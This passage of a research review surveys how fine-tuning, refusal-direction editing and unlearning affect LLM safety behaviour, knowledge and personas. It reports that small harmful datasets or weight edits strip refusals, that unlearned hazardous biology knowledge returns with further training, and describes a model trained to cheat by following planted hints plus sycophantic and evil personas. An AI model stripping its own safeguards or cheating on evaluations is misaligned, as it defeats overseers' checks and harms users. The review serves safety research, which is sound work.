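The theorem assumes that every dataset follows a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve where a few items have most of the weight, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of the theory. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent of each other. Olmo 3 clearly breaks this condition, because its midtraining data already contains instructions and answers.

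The theorem's most important simplification is that it ignores the order of training. It assumes the model fits all three datasets as one pool, but post-training comes after pretraining, and later examples have an influence out of proportion to their number. If only the sizes of the datasets mattered, a thousand examples could hardly have turned LLaMA 65B into LIMA, so a theory of why post-training is fragile also has to explain why it works so well.

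The 2024 version also uses signs inconsistently. It defines the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the text treats a higher value as worse. Under the printed definition, the new examples would make both earlier datasets easier to compress. The sign does not affect the ratio k, but the conclusion that the model loses its post-training does not follow until the sign is settled.

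### Does harmless training pull a model back?

A later study measured distance from the pretrained model directly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. They chose the examples by gradient size, which is how strongly an example would change the weights. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of the pretrained and the aligned versions, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions:

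| Model and examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

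Before this training, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. Examples with large gradients did the most damage and left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity would predict. But Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one. The evidence for a return to the pretrained model was weaker in the weights. In the last layer, larger gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than moderate ones did, and in the middle layers there was no difference.

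Bach and colleagues also found that the examples with large gradients were typically classification tasks and short factual questions, where the chat model would write a long answer but the training data has a short one. This mismatch in format could therefore cause much of the change without any special pull from pretraining. Their experiment did not vary the size of the pretraining or post-training data, so it did not test the theory's central prediction that the damage grows in proportion to k.

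Other results suggest that harmless training doesn't always weaken alignment. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained five chat models on each of five ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries and summarising conversations. Mistral 7B answered 11.7% of harmful questions before this training and up to 21.3% after it. The two Llama-2 models never answered more than 1.3%, and Gemma 2B became very slightly safer. The training was light, using small adapters and one pass through the data, but a general pull towards pretraining should have affected the models more evenly.

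The content of the training data mattered far more. When Yang and colleagues mixed 500 harmful examples into the roughly 77,000 database examples, Llama-2 7B answered 53.1% of harmful questions, compared with 0% after training on the clean data. Its score on database queries still rose slightly, from 78.9% to 80.1%.

### Knowledge can fall too

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used a much wider set of measures to test whether further training spares everything except alignment, as those results might suggest. They took seven chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained them further on legal or medical material mixed with general data. One method was instruction fine-tuning, the same kind of training as SFT, on 60,000 examples. The other was DPO on 126,000 preference examples. They then compared each model with its original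 chat version on 28 benchmarks.

After instruction fine-tuning, the group of tests for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. Several measures of behaviour fell much further:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
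| Attempting underspecified tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% | largely unaffected |
| Length and detail | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

These percentages are relative to the original score, so a model that began at 60 points and lost 11.3% would end at about 53. The same percentage can matter more in one row than in another. Losing 40% of correct answers would be far worse than using 40% fewer bullet points, which may be harmless or even welcome.

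The fall in the first row still contradicts the claim that further training leaves knowledge scores unchanged, but it is weaker evidence that the models forgot facts. The row combines mathematics and programming with exam questions and factual recall, and Thede and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to mathematics and code. Post-training contributes a good deal to those skills, so a model could lose some of them and still keep nearly everything it learned in pretraining.

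On multilingual tests, Llama lost up to 29.4% after instruction fine-tuning, while Gemma was largely unaffected. A Qwen model with 80 billion weights gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval after legal training but lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests. A model can evidently keep an ability in English while getting worse at using it in other languages.

Llama lost more of its instruction following than of its knowledge and skills, while Gemma showed the reverse. This resembles a double dissociation, but it compares two different models that may each depend on their internal machinery in different ways, so the pattern doesn't rule out a single underlying quantity within either one.

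The simpler explanation for these changes is that the models picked up patterns in the new examples; they don't seem to have returned to the base model. Gemma and Llama increasingly declined underspecified tasks, and there is no reason to expect a base model to do that more often. Their answers also became shorter and more uniform. If this explanation is right, the direction of a change depends on both the new data and what the model learned before, and training moves a chat model towards its base only if the data resembles pretraining text, as Morris's did.

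Blending the further-trained weights with those of the original chat model reduced the losses, but it also reduced the improvement on legal tasks. Restricting the size of the update had a similar drawback. The training method mattered more. Under matched conditions, DPO produced an average loss of about 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for instruction fine-tuning.

### Whether the loss is permanent

Some of these losses were easy to reverse. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO after instruction fine-tuning, Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Its coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it, and its mathematics scores partly recovered. But the higher scores alone are not enough to tell whether Llama relearned these abilities from the preference examples or regained access to abilities it still had.

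Yang and colleagues restored refusals differently, by copying selected weights from the original chat model. They used a small set of harmful prompts (256, for example) to find weights whose old values would bring back the original model's internal response to such prompts. If restoring a weight hurt the new task, they undid the change. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the average share of harmful questions answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance dropped by 2.93%.

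Anyone who has kept the original model can therefore reverse the loss. The result also suggests that relatively few weights are enough to restore refusal. But the missing information comes from the original model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the damaged model still contained it.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who studied gradient size, makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. The researchers measured the loss on individual texts before and after fine-tuning. The correlations between the two sets of losses were between 0.77 and 0.995 on harmful material, but mostly below 0.3 on ordinary instructions.

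A high correlation means that the same harmful texts remained relatively hard to predict, but not that the model would still refuse. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though harmful answers had become more likely. The researchers also restored safety with further training that raised the loss on harmful examples and limited any damage to performance on ordinary ones. This reduced harmful responses to 3.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, but it gave the models new information about what to avoid.

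Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, a study from August 2026, looked at recovery without setting out to produce it. They built the suppression of refusal directly into the weights of five chat models, using the method that Arditi and colleagues had introduced or a gentler variant of it. They then gave the edited models ordinary further training and counted refusals on 100 harmful requests:

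| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Refusal partly returned under SFT and hardly at all under RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the datasets and settings differed. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were explicit refusals, which the model learned to imitate. The RLHF data included harmful prompts but no refusals to imitate. RLHF could reward a refusal only when the model produced one, and after the edit it rarely did.

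A second edit, which made answers shorter, supports the view that the SFT data matters. The edit cut average length from 108 tokens to 61, and length rose only to 69 after SFT, whose data contained little that worked against short answers. SOLAR, however, returned to its original length.

The obvious explanation for the return of refusal is that SFT undid the edit. Glass and colleagues tested this by comparing the edit E with the later change U that training made to the weights:

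share reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The share would be 1 if training exactly cancelled the edit, so that U = −E, and 0 if U were at right angles to E. It was at most 0.79% in all 20 runs, so the edit was still almost entirely in place when the models had started to refuse again.

The models must therefore have come to refuse in some other way. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models may have reused existing mechanisms, but did not trace them. They also expect, but did not test, that suppressing the original direction again would no longer remove the refusals. The result means that in removal experiments generally, a behaviour may return even if the edit that removed it stays intact.

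The recovery does not establish that the edited models had kept the ability to refuse, because Glass and colleagues gave the same SFT only to chat models that already refused, with and without the edit. Two findings do suggest that the ability remained: refusals made up only a small share of the training data, and Arditi and colleagues found that an edited model could still write a refusal when asked to. Giving the same SFT to a base model would show how much refusal these examples can teach from scratch. If the base model also ended up refusing about 60% of harmful requests, the recovery could be explained without any remnant of the earlier training. If it refused far less, the difference would measure what the edited models had kept.

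## Unlearning a behaviour and unlearning a fact

Further training can weaken a chat model's refusals, formatting or mathematics, usually as a side effect. Unlearning deliberately targets a behaviour or a body of knowledge for removal. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a model keeps its knowledge after losing a behaviour, and whether it still behaves like an assistant after losing knowledge.

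### The unlearning objective

Most methods use a forget set, which contains examples of the target, and a retain set, which contains ordinary text or good answers. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_F(θ) + α · L_R(θ)

The forget loss L_F falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss L_R rises if it gets worse on the retain set. If α, the weight on L_R, is too small, the model loses much more than the target, and if it is too large, the target remains.

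The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the pretraining loss on the forget set:

L_F = average of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This loss has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Without a retain loss, training can keep lowering it until the model is useless. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from three models. The models' scores on hazardous biology questions fell to about 25%, which is chance with four options, but their MMLU scores also fell, to between 23% and 28%.

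Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself. The training updates shrink once the model assigns the forget text a much lower probability than the copy does. A variant called SimNPO doesn't use the copy.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced together with the test of hazardous knowledge, changes the model's internal states:

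L_F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_R = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here h(t) is the state for token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same state in the original model, u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to push the state. Training moves the states for hazardous text to a meaningless part of the space and leaves those for ordinary text where they were.

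The best α differs greatly between models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), α was adjusted during training and ended at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another. Even a well-chosen α has drawbacks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current methods can make models safer but sacrifice some good uses of the removed capabilities.

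### Removing a persona

A persona can affect the answer to any question, whereas a fact appears in a limited set of answers. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built PersonaUnlearnBench to test whether unlearning can remove something so general. The September 2026 benchmark covers six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 70 billion weights and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, which for the sycophantic one is a supportive but honest assistant.

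The forget and retain sets come from the same questions. One user, for instance, plans to take out a variable-rate mortgage because a friend said fixed rates are for suckers. The model answers once with a system prompt to flatter the user and once with a prompt to give honest support. The flattering answer goes into the forget set and the honest one into the retain set. Li and colleagues selected 400 such pairs of answers for each model and persona. They tested the edited models on 50 new questions, each with five newly worded pairs of prompts.

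The benchmark scores four things from 0 to 100:

- Target forgetting is high if the persona stays absent even when the prompt asks for it.
- Counterpart preservation measures how well the model adopts the desirable persona on request.
- Response quality measures whether answers are coherent, relevant and complete, whatever their persona.
- General utility is the average of MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

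In a short trial on the impolite persona in Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning failed in two ways. NPO made the model much less likely to reproduce its old rude answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model wrote new rude answers. Gradient ascent and RMU scored 73.7 and 75.0 on forgetting but only about 1 on response quality. The judge could assess only 19 and 3 of their 250 answers, respectively, because the rest were too broken to count as polite or rude.

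With longer training and tuned settings, the standard methods mostly failed by leaving the persona in place, though they sometimes worked. NPO scored 99.5 on the sycophantic persona in Llama but 8.8 on the hallucinating one.

Li and colleagues' own method, PACE, works on the internal state just before the model starts to answer. It first finds a persona direction v, the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. Its forget loss is

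L_F = average of max(0, s − s₀ + m)

where s is the projection onto v under the prompt that asks for the persona, s₀ is the original model's projection for the same question under the counterpart prompt, and m is a margin. The other loss pulls the rest of the state towards the counterpart's state. A request for a rude answer then leads to roughly the internal state that a request for a polite one used to produce.

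PACE had the highest forgetting score in 14 of 15 comparisons with other methods, though sometimes only narrowly. These are some of its scores before and after the edit:

| Model and persona | Forgetting | Counterpart | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, impolite | 3.7 → 100.0 | 74.6 → 73.6 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 68.7 → 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 68.5 → 67.7 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
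| Qwen3.5 9B, sycophantic | 0.5 → 79.6 | 81.0 → 81.8 | 78.5 → 95.8 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, impolite | 0.0 → 100.0 | 72.0 → 72.9 | 73.3 → 94.6 | 74.0 → 68.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, sycophantic | 0.0 → 52.8 | 82.9 → 79.9 | 82.1 → 90.5 | 79.2 → 79.3 |

The quality score often rises, probably because half of it comes from answers to prompts that ask for the unwanted persona, and the judge gave rude or flattering answers low marks.

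Individual benchmark scores changed much more than the utility average. In Gemma 4 12B, removing the impolite persona lowered MMLU by 13.9 points and IFEval by only 0.6. In Llama, removing the same persona lowered MMLU by 5.9 and IFEval by 10.5. In Qwen3.5 9B, removing the hallucinating persona raised MMLU by 11.4. Qwen cannot have learned law or medicine by unlearning a persona, so much of that gain must come from how it picks its answers. Gemma's loss may have a similar cause. Most of these changes are far larger than the half-point average loss that Arditi and colleagues measured after removing refusal.

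The removed personas were hard to bring back by prompting. Li and colleagues had another language model write five successive attempts to revive each persona in Llama, and scored Llama on its worst answer to each question. The forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for the sycophantic persona and from 90.5 to 70.5 for the hallucinating one, but stayed above 90 for the other three. These tests changed only the prompts, so they don't show whether further training would restore the personas.

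PACE removes characters that a system prompt has to ask for, not the default assistant, and it trains the model to answer such prompts as a considerate assistant would. In that respect it resembles activation capping more than a removal of post-training. The results show that training can suppress a general manner of answering and keep its opposite, and that how far exam scores fall depends heavily on the model. To learn what a model keeps without its assistant persona, someone would have to put the assistant's own answers in the forget set.

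### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

In May 2026, Atil and colleagues compared the two kinds of target more directly by training four models with 7 to 8 billion weights to unlearn either dangerous knowledge or toxic language. An RMU-like objective designed for knowledge cut toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective designed for toxicity cut it by 6–24%.

For knowledge, they kept RMU's random direction but compared only the directions of internal states, not their lengths. For toxicity, they trained a probe at each of nine layers to recognise toxic text, then trained the model to make its states on such text perpendicular to the probe's direction. They used a separate direction for each layer because the toxicity direction changes considerably between layers.

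They combined forgetting and retained ability in one score:

S = Ū · R̄

Ū measures how completely the target is gone, and R̄ is the MMLU score rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0. A model that has forgotten everything therefore scores 0.

| Model | Knowledge: unedited | RMU | New objective | Toxicity: unedited | RMU | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
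| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU did no better on toxicity than leaving the models unchanged. But it also barely helped unlearn knowledge, except in Mistral, so the table only weakly supports the idea that RMU suits knowledge and not behaviour. The new knowledge objective failed completely on Llama, where a score of 0.00 most likely means MMLU fell to chance.

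The toxicity objective also acts on more layers than RMU and uses directions learned from examples, and either difference might have helped. A fuller comparison would also test the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge. Still, the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that methods built to suppress particular content often fail to suppress a behaviour that can appear with any content.

### Removing knowledge and keeping the assistant

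The other half of a double dissociation requires a model to lose selected knowledge and keep its behaviour. Developers of open models want this because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) described research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. It called reducing these capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution" and reported no scores for such a separation.

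REX, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, provides some. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, the router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In the next round of training, hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router, while the model processes ordinary text without the new experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and use a light version of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model. For post-training, they put the deleted experts back, train the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers,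 and delete the experts again.

The results for biology were:

| Model | Test | Original | Experts deleted, before post-training | Experts present, after post-training | Experts deleted, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | WMDP | 83.2 | 32.4 | 81.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | MMLU | 82.4 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | IFEval | – | – | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| Intern-S2 | WMDP | 83.4 | 29.6 | 78.6 | 55.0 |
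| Intern-S2 | MMLU | 85.0 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| Intern-S2 | IFEval | – | – | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 4 | WMDP | 78.9 | 33.6 | 76.4 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 4 | MMLU | 74.3 | 68.7 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 4 | IFEval | – | – | 26.1 | 28.1 |

The last two columns are the cleanest comparison, because the two models in each row share every weight except those of the deleted experts and their router entries. Deleting the experts lowers WMDP by 24 to 39 points. MMLU falls by 1.5 to 3.4 points, and IFEval stays the same or rises slightly. Intern-S2 provides the best evidence on behaviour, because the other two models already followed instructions poorly before the deletion and so had less of that ability to lose.

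Similar experiments on cybersecurity questions gave a slightly less clear-cut result. Deleting the experts after post-training lowered WMDP scores by 11 to 26 points and IFEval scores by 1 to 3 points.

This effect depends on which experts are deleted. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, before the RMU step, its WMDP score averaged 78.9. Deleting the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3. The MMLU score was almost the same in both cases.

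The model also lost some legitimate knowledge in the removal. In Qwen3.5 before post-training, accuracy on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, but on the other subjects it fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. A user asking this model ordinary medical questions would notice the difference. The average MMLU score understates the loss because those ten subjects make up only 15% of the questions.

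### Erased or only harder to reach

A model that scores low after unlearning may still have the knowledge. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs cannot establish whether the knowledge is gone, because it may stay hidden until a paraphrased question or some harmless training brings it out.

Training an unlearned model on unrelated text is a useful test of whether it still holds the facts, because any that come back must have been in the weights already. Jin and colleagues took the life-science parts out of their post-training data and trained every unlearned model on the rest. This raised Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score from 44.1 after RMU to 78.3, close to the original 83.2. Gemma 4, which had been unlearned using gradient ascent with a retain loss, went from 28.6 to 77.4. Both methods had mostly made the knowledge harder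 to access rather than removing it.

REX held up better, but the headline result, a rise from 32.4 to only 42.8 in Qwen3.5, comes from training with the extra experts attached. New hazardous learning could collect in those experts and leave with them. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. Another of Jin and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that situation, because it trained the model after the experts were gone:

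| Model | Experts deleted | RMU applied as well | After further training without the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the WMDP score returned almost exactly to its level before RMU, but not to the original level of about 83. The simplest reading is that RMU had only suppressed knowledge, whereas deleting the experts had removed some. In Gemma 4, part of RMU's effect also lasted.

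Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is much harder than undoing its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer can undo existing safeguards in open models. Models whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude risky biology resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training designed to teach it, and the filtering did not reduce their general ability.

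Unlearned behaviours can return too. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained gpt-oss-20b to cheat on exam questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then tried to train the cheating out. These are the shares of questions on which a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one:

| Method | Right after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
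|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL, their own method | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that often starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. The rate was 70.3% before suppression, so even with plain SFT, most of the improvement remained after unrelated training.

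Gradient ascent did badly again. It cut cheating in the smaller Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, the best result for that model by cheating rate alone, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

### Is there a double dissociation within one model?

For instruction following, Jin and colleagues' results contain one. These are the scores for Intern-S2 after different ways of unlearning biology, followed by the same post-training:

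| Method | IFEval | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 78.9 | 84.5 |
| SimNPO | 65.8 | 75.6 |
| REX | 78.6 | 55.0 |

After SimNPO, the model followed instructions less well than after REX, but it kept more of the hazardous knowledge. A difference in how much of the model each method left intact can't explain both results.

Gemma 4 12B shows the same pattern with general exam knowledge. Li and colleagues used each of two methods to remove its impolite persona almost completely. Gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered IFEval by 20.7 points and raised MMLU by 1.3. PACE lowered IFEval by 0.6 and MMLU by 13.9. The two methods' average utility scores were 68.9 and 68.8.

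Neither experiment was designed to make this comparison, and each pattern comes from single training runs. IFEval also measures only a small part of the assistant persona. Neither group tested whether the default assistant still refused harmful requests or called itself an AI.

For the persona as a whole, the comparison therefore still relies on different models, because Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from older chat models, while REX removes knowledge from newer ones. The removals also differ in breadth, since REX removes one subject out of many. A direct test would use two copies of one post-trained model with REX's extra experts, suppress refusal in one copy and delete the experts from the other, and then run the same tests of refusal, self-description, tone and knowledge on both.

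## What differs inside base and post-trained models

Removal experiments change a post-trained model and then test its answers. Researchers can also compare the internal states of a base model and its post-trained version without changing either. If post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining, the two models should retrieve facts in much the same way and differ mainly in how they turn a request into an answer.

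### Activation patching

Activation patching shows which internal states an answer depends on. The researcher copies a state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Take two statements that differ only in the city:

- True: "The city of Paris is in France."
- False: "The city of Seattle is in France."

The researcher adds "This statement is:" to each, and the model should continue with TRUE or FALSE. The experiment takes three runs:

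1. The model reads the true statement, and the researcher records its state at every layer and token.
2. The model reads the false statement and answers FALSE.
3. The model reads the false statement again, but the researcher replaces one state with the state recorded at the same layer and position in the first run.

If the third run ends in TRUE, the copied state carried the information that determined the answer. Copying an early state at the city's position flips the answer because the later layers then process Paris instead of Seattle. Copying a state at the opening "The" changes nothing, because the two runs are still identical at that point. Copying a late state at the last token also flips the answer, but only because the model has already computed the answer by then.

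The score for each copy is

M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

With 32 layers and 15 tokens, there are 480 states to copy, one at a time. The scores show where the information passes on its way to the answer.

### Where the two models retrieve facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and for a version with only supervised fine-tuning. The seven sets of statements covered the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers, the meanings of Spanish words, negated versions of some of these, and facts taken from the fine-tuning data. Each prompt began with four labelled examples.

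The maps were nearly the same. Correlations with the base model's map ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 for the instruct model and from 0.979 to 0.998 for the fine-tuned one. In every version, the copies that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. The result was the same for facts from the fine-tuning data.

These correlations probably make the models look a little more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every score in the lower half of the range to zero, and two maps that are mostly zeros tend to correlate. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In addition, any model that can do the task has to use the subject, the object and the last token, so the correlation between two unrelated models would be a useful baseline.

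States copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states copied from the post-trained model often failed to change the base model's answer. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. This is encouraging for removal experiments, because a post-trained model whose states move back towards the base model's should still be able to use them. But any ability that relies on the new representations could suffer.

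The statements test only a small part of a model's knowledge. They are short and unambiguous, and the model only has to classify them as true or false. Comparing seventy-eight with seventy-three, for example, requires little recall. None of the statements requires the model to produce a rare date unprompted or combine several facts in a diagnosis. The maps show where information passes while the model processes a statement, but not which weights store the fact.

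A model may store knowledge in the same place as another model and still be unable to use it, as Laubrock found when testing base models on negated statements. Du and colleagues had a related problem with a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. On negated statements about Spanish words, it gave TRUE an average probability of about 78% even when the statement was false, and its patching map had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's. They explain that patching can't locate anything when a model leans towards TRUE whatever it reads. The method therefore works only on models that already answer well. If an edited model starts to fail, patching may not show whether the model has lost the fact or the ability to report it.

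### Truthfulness and confidence

Du and colleagues also extracted a truthfulness direction from the states for true and false statements. They used it as a probe, trained it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
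| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe scored within 3.8 points of the instruct model's own probe on every set, and did better on half of them. Adding the truthfulness direction also changes the instruct model's answers. The model normally rejects the statement that Paris is in China, but it gave TRUE a probability of 0.94 after the researchers added the direction from either model.

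Post-training often makes models overconfident, as Hu and colleagues found in Gemma. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. They identified ten in each model and compared five pairs of base and post-trained models. In every pair, the two models shared at least eight of the ten, with nearly the same properties, so something else must account for the change in confidence.

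### Refusal in base models

The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues took a direction from each version of Llama 3.1 8B and used it on the instruct model, removing it for harmful requests and adding it for harmless ones:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
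| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affects the instruct model's refusals, so Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the direction. But the base model's direction also has little effect in the base model itself, where removing it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. The method may have found a poor direction, because in a model that seldom refuses, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their topics.

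The result also varies between models. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's direction from the instruct model lowered the refusal rate only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it lowered the rate from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% achieved with the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as unsuccessful transfers, but the Qwen result looks more like a success.

Experiments in the other direction suggest more continuity. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model almost eliminated its refusals, and adding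 it raised the refusal rate to over 88%. Kissane and colleagues infer that post-training strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

The base version of LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, but removing a single direction did not stop the refusals. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, included long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand or can't help.

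This difference may come from the training data. LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, whereas the other two models may have been trained on many ChatGPT refusals posted online. Commenters on the post added that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data in its pretraining, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. These base models, like Olmo 3, were trained on more than raw web text.

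A base model's refusal rate also depends on the prompt, because the model can refuse when an assistant in the dialogue would plausibly refuse. One commenter found that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. With an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. The 48% rate is therefore specific to the three models and the prompts used.

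Still, a base model's refusal rate is a useful reference point for removal experiments. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while the instruct model refused 1% after its refusal direction was removed. Removing the direction also suppressed refusals that the base model would have given, so it did not return the model to its state before post-training.

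### From recognising harm to refusing

To refuse selectively, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then produce a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, October 2026) measured the two steps separately in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

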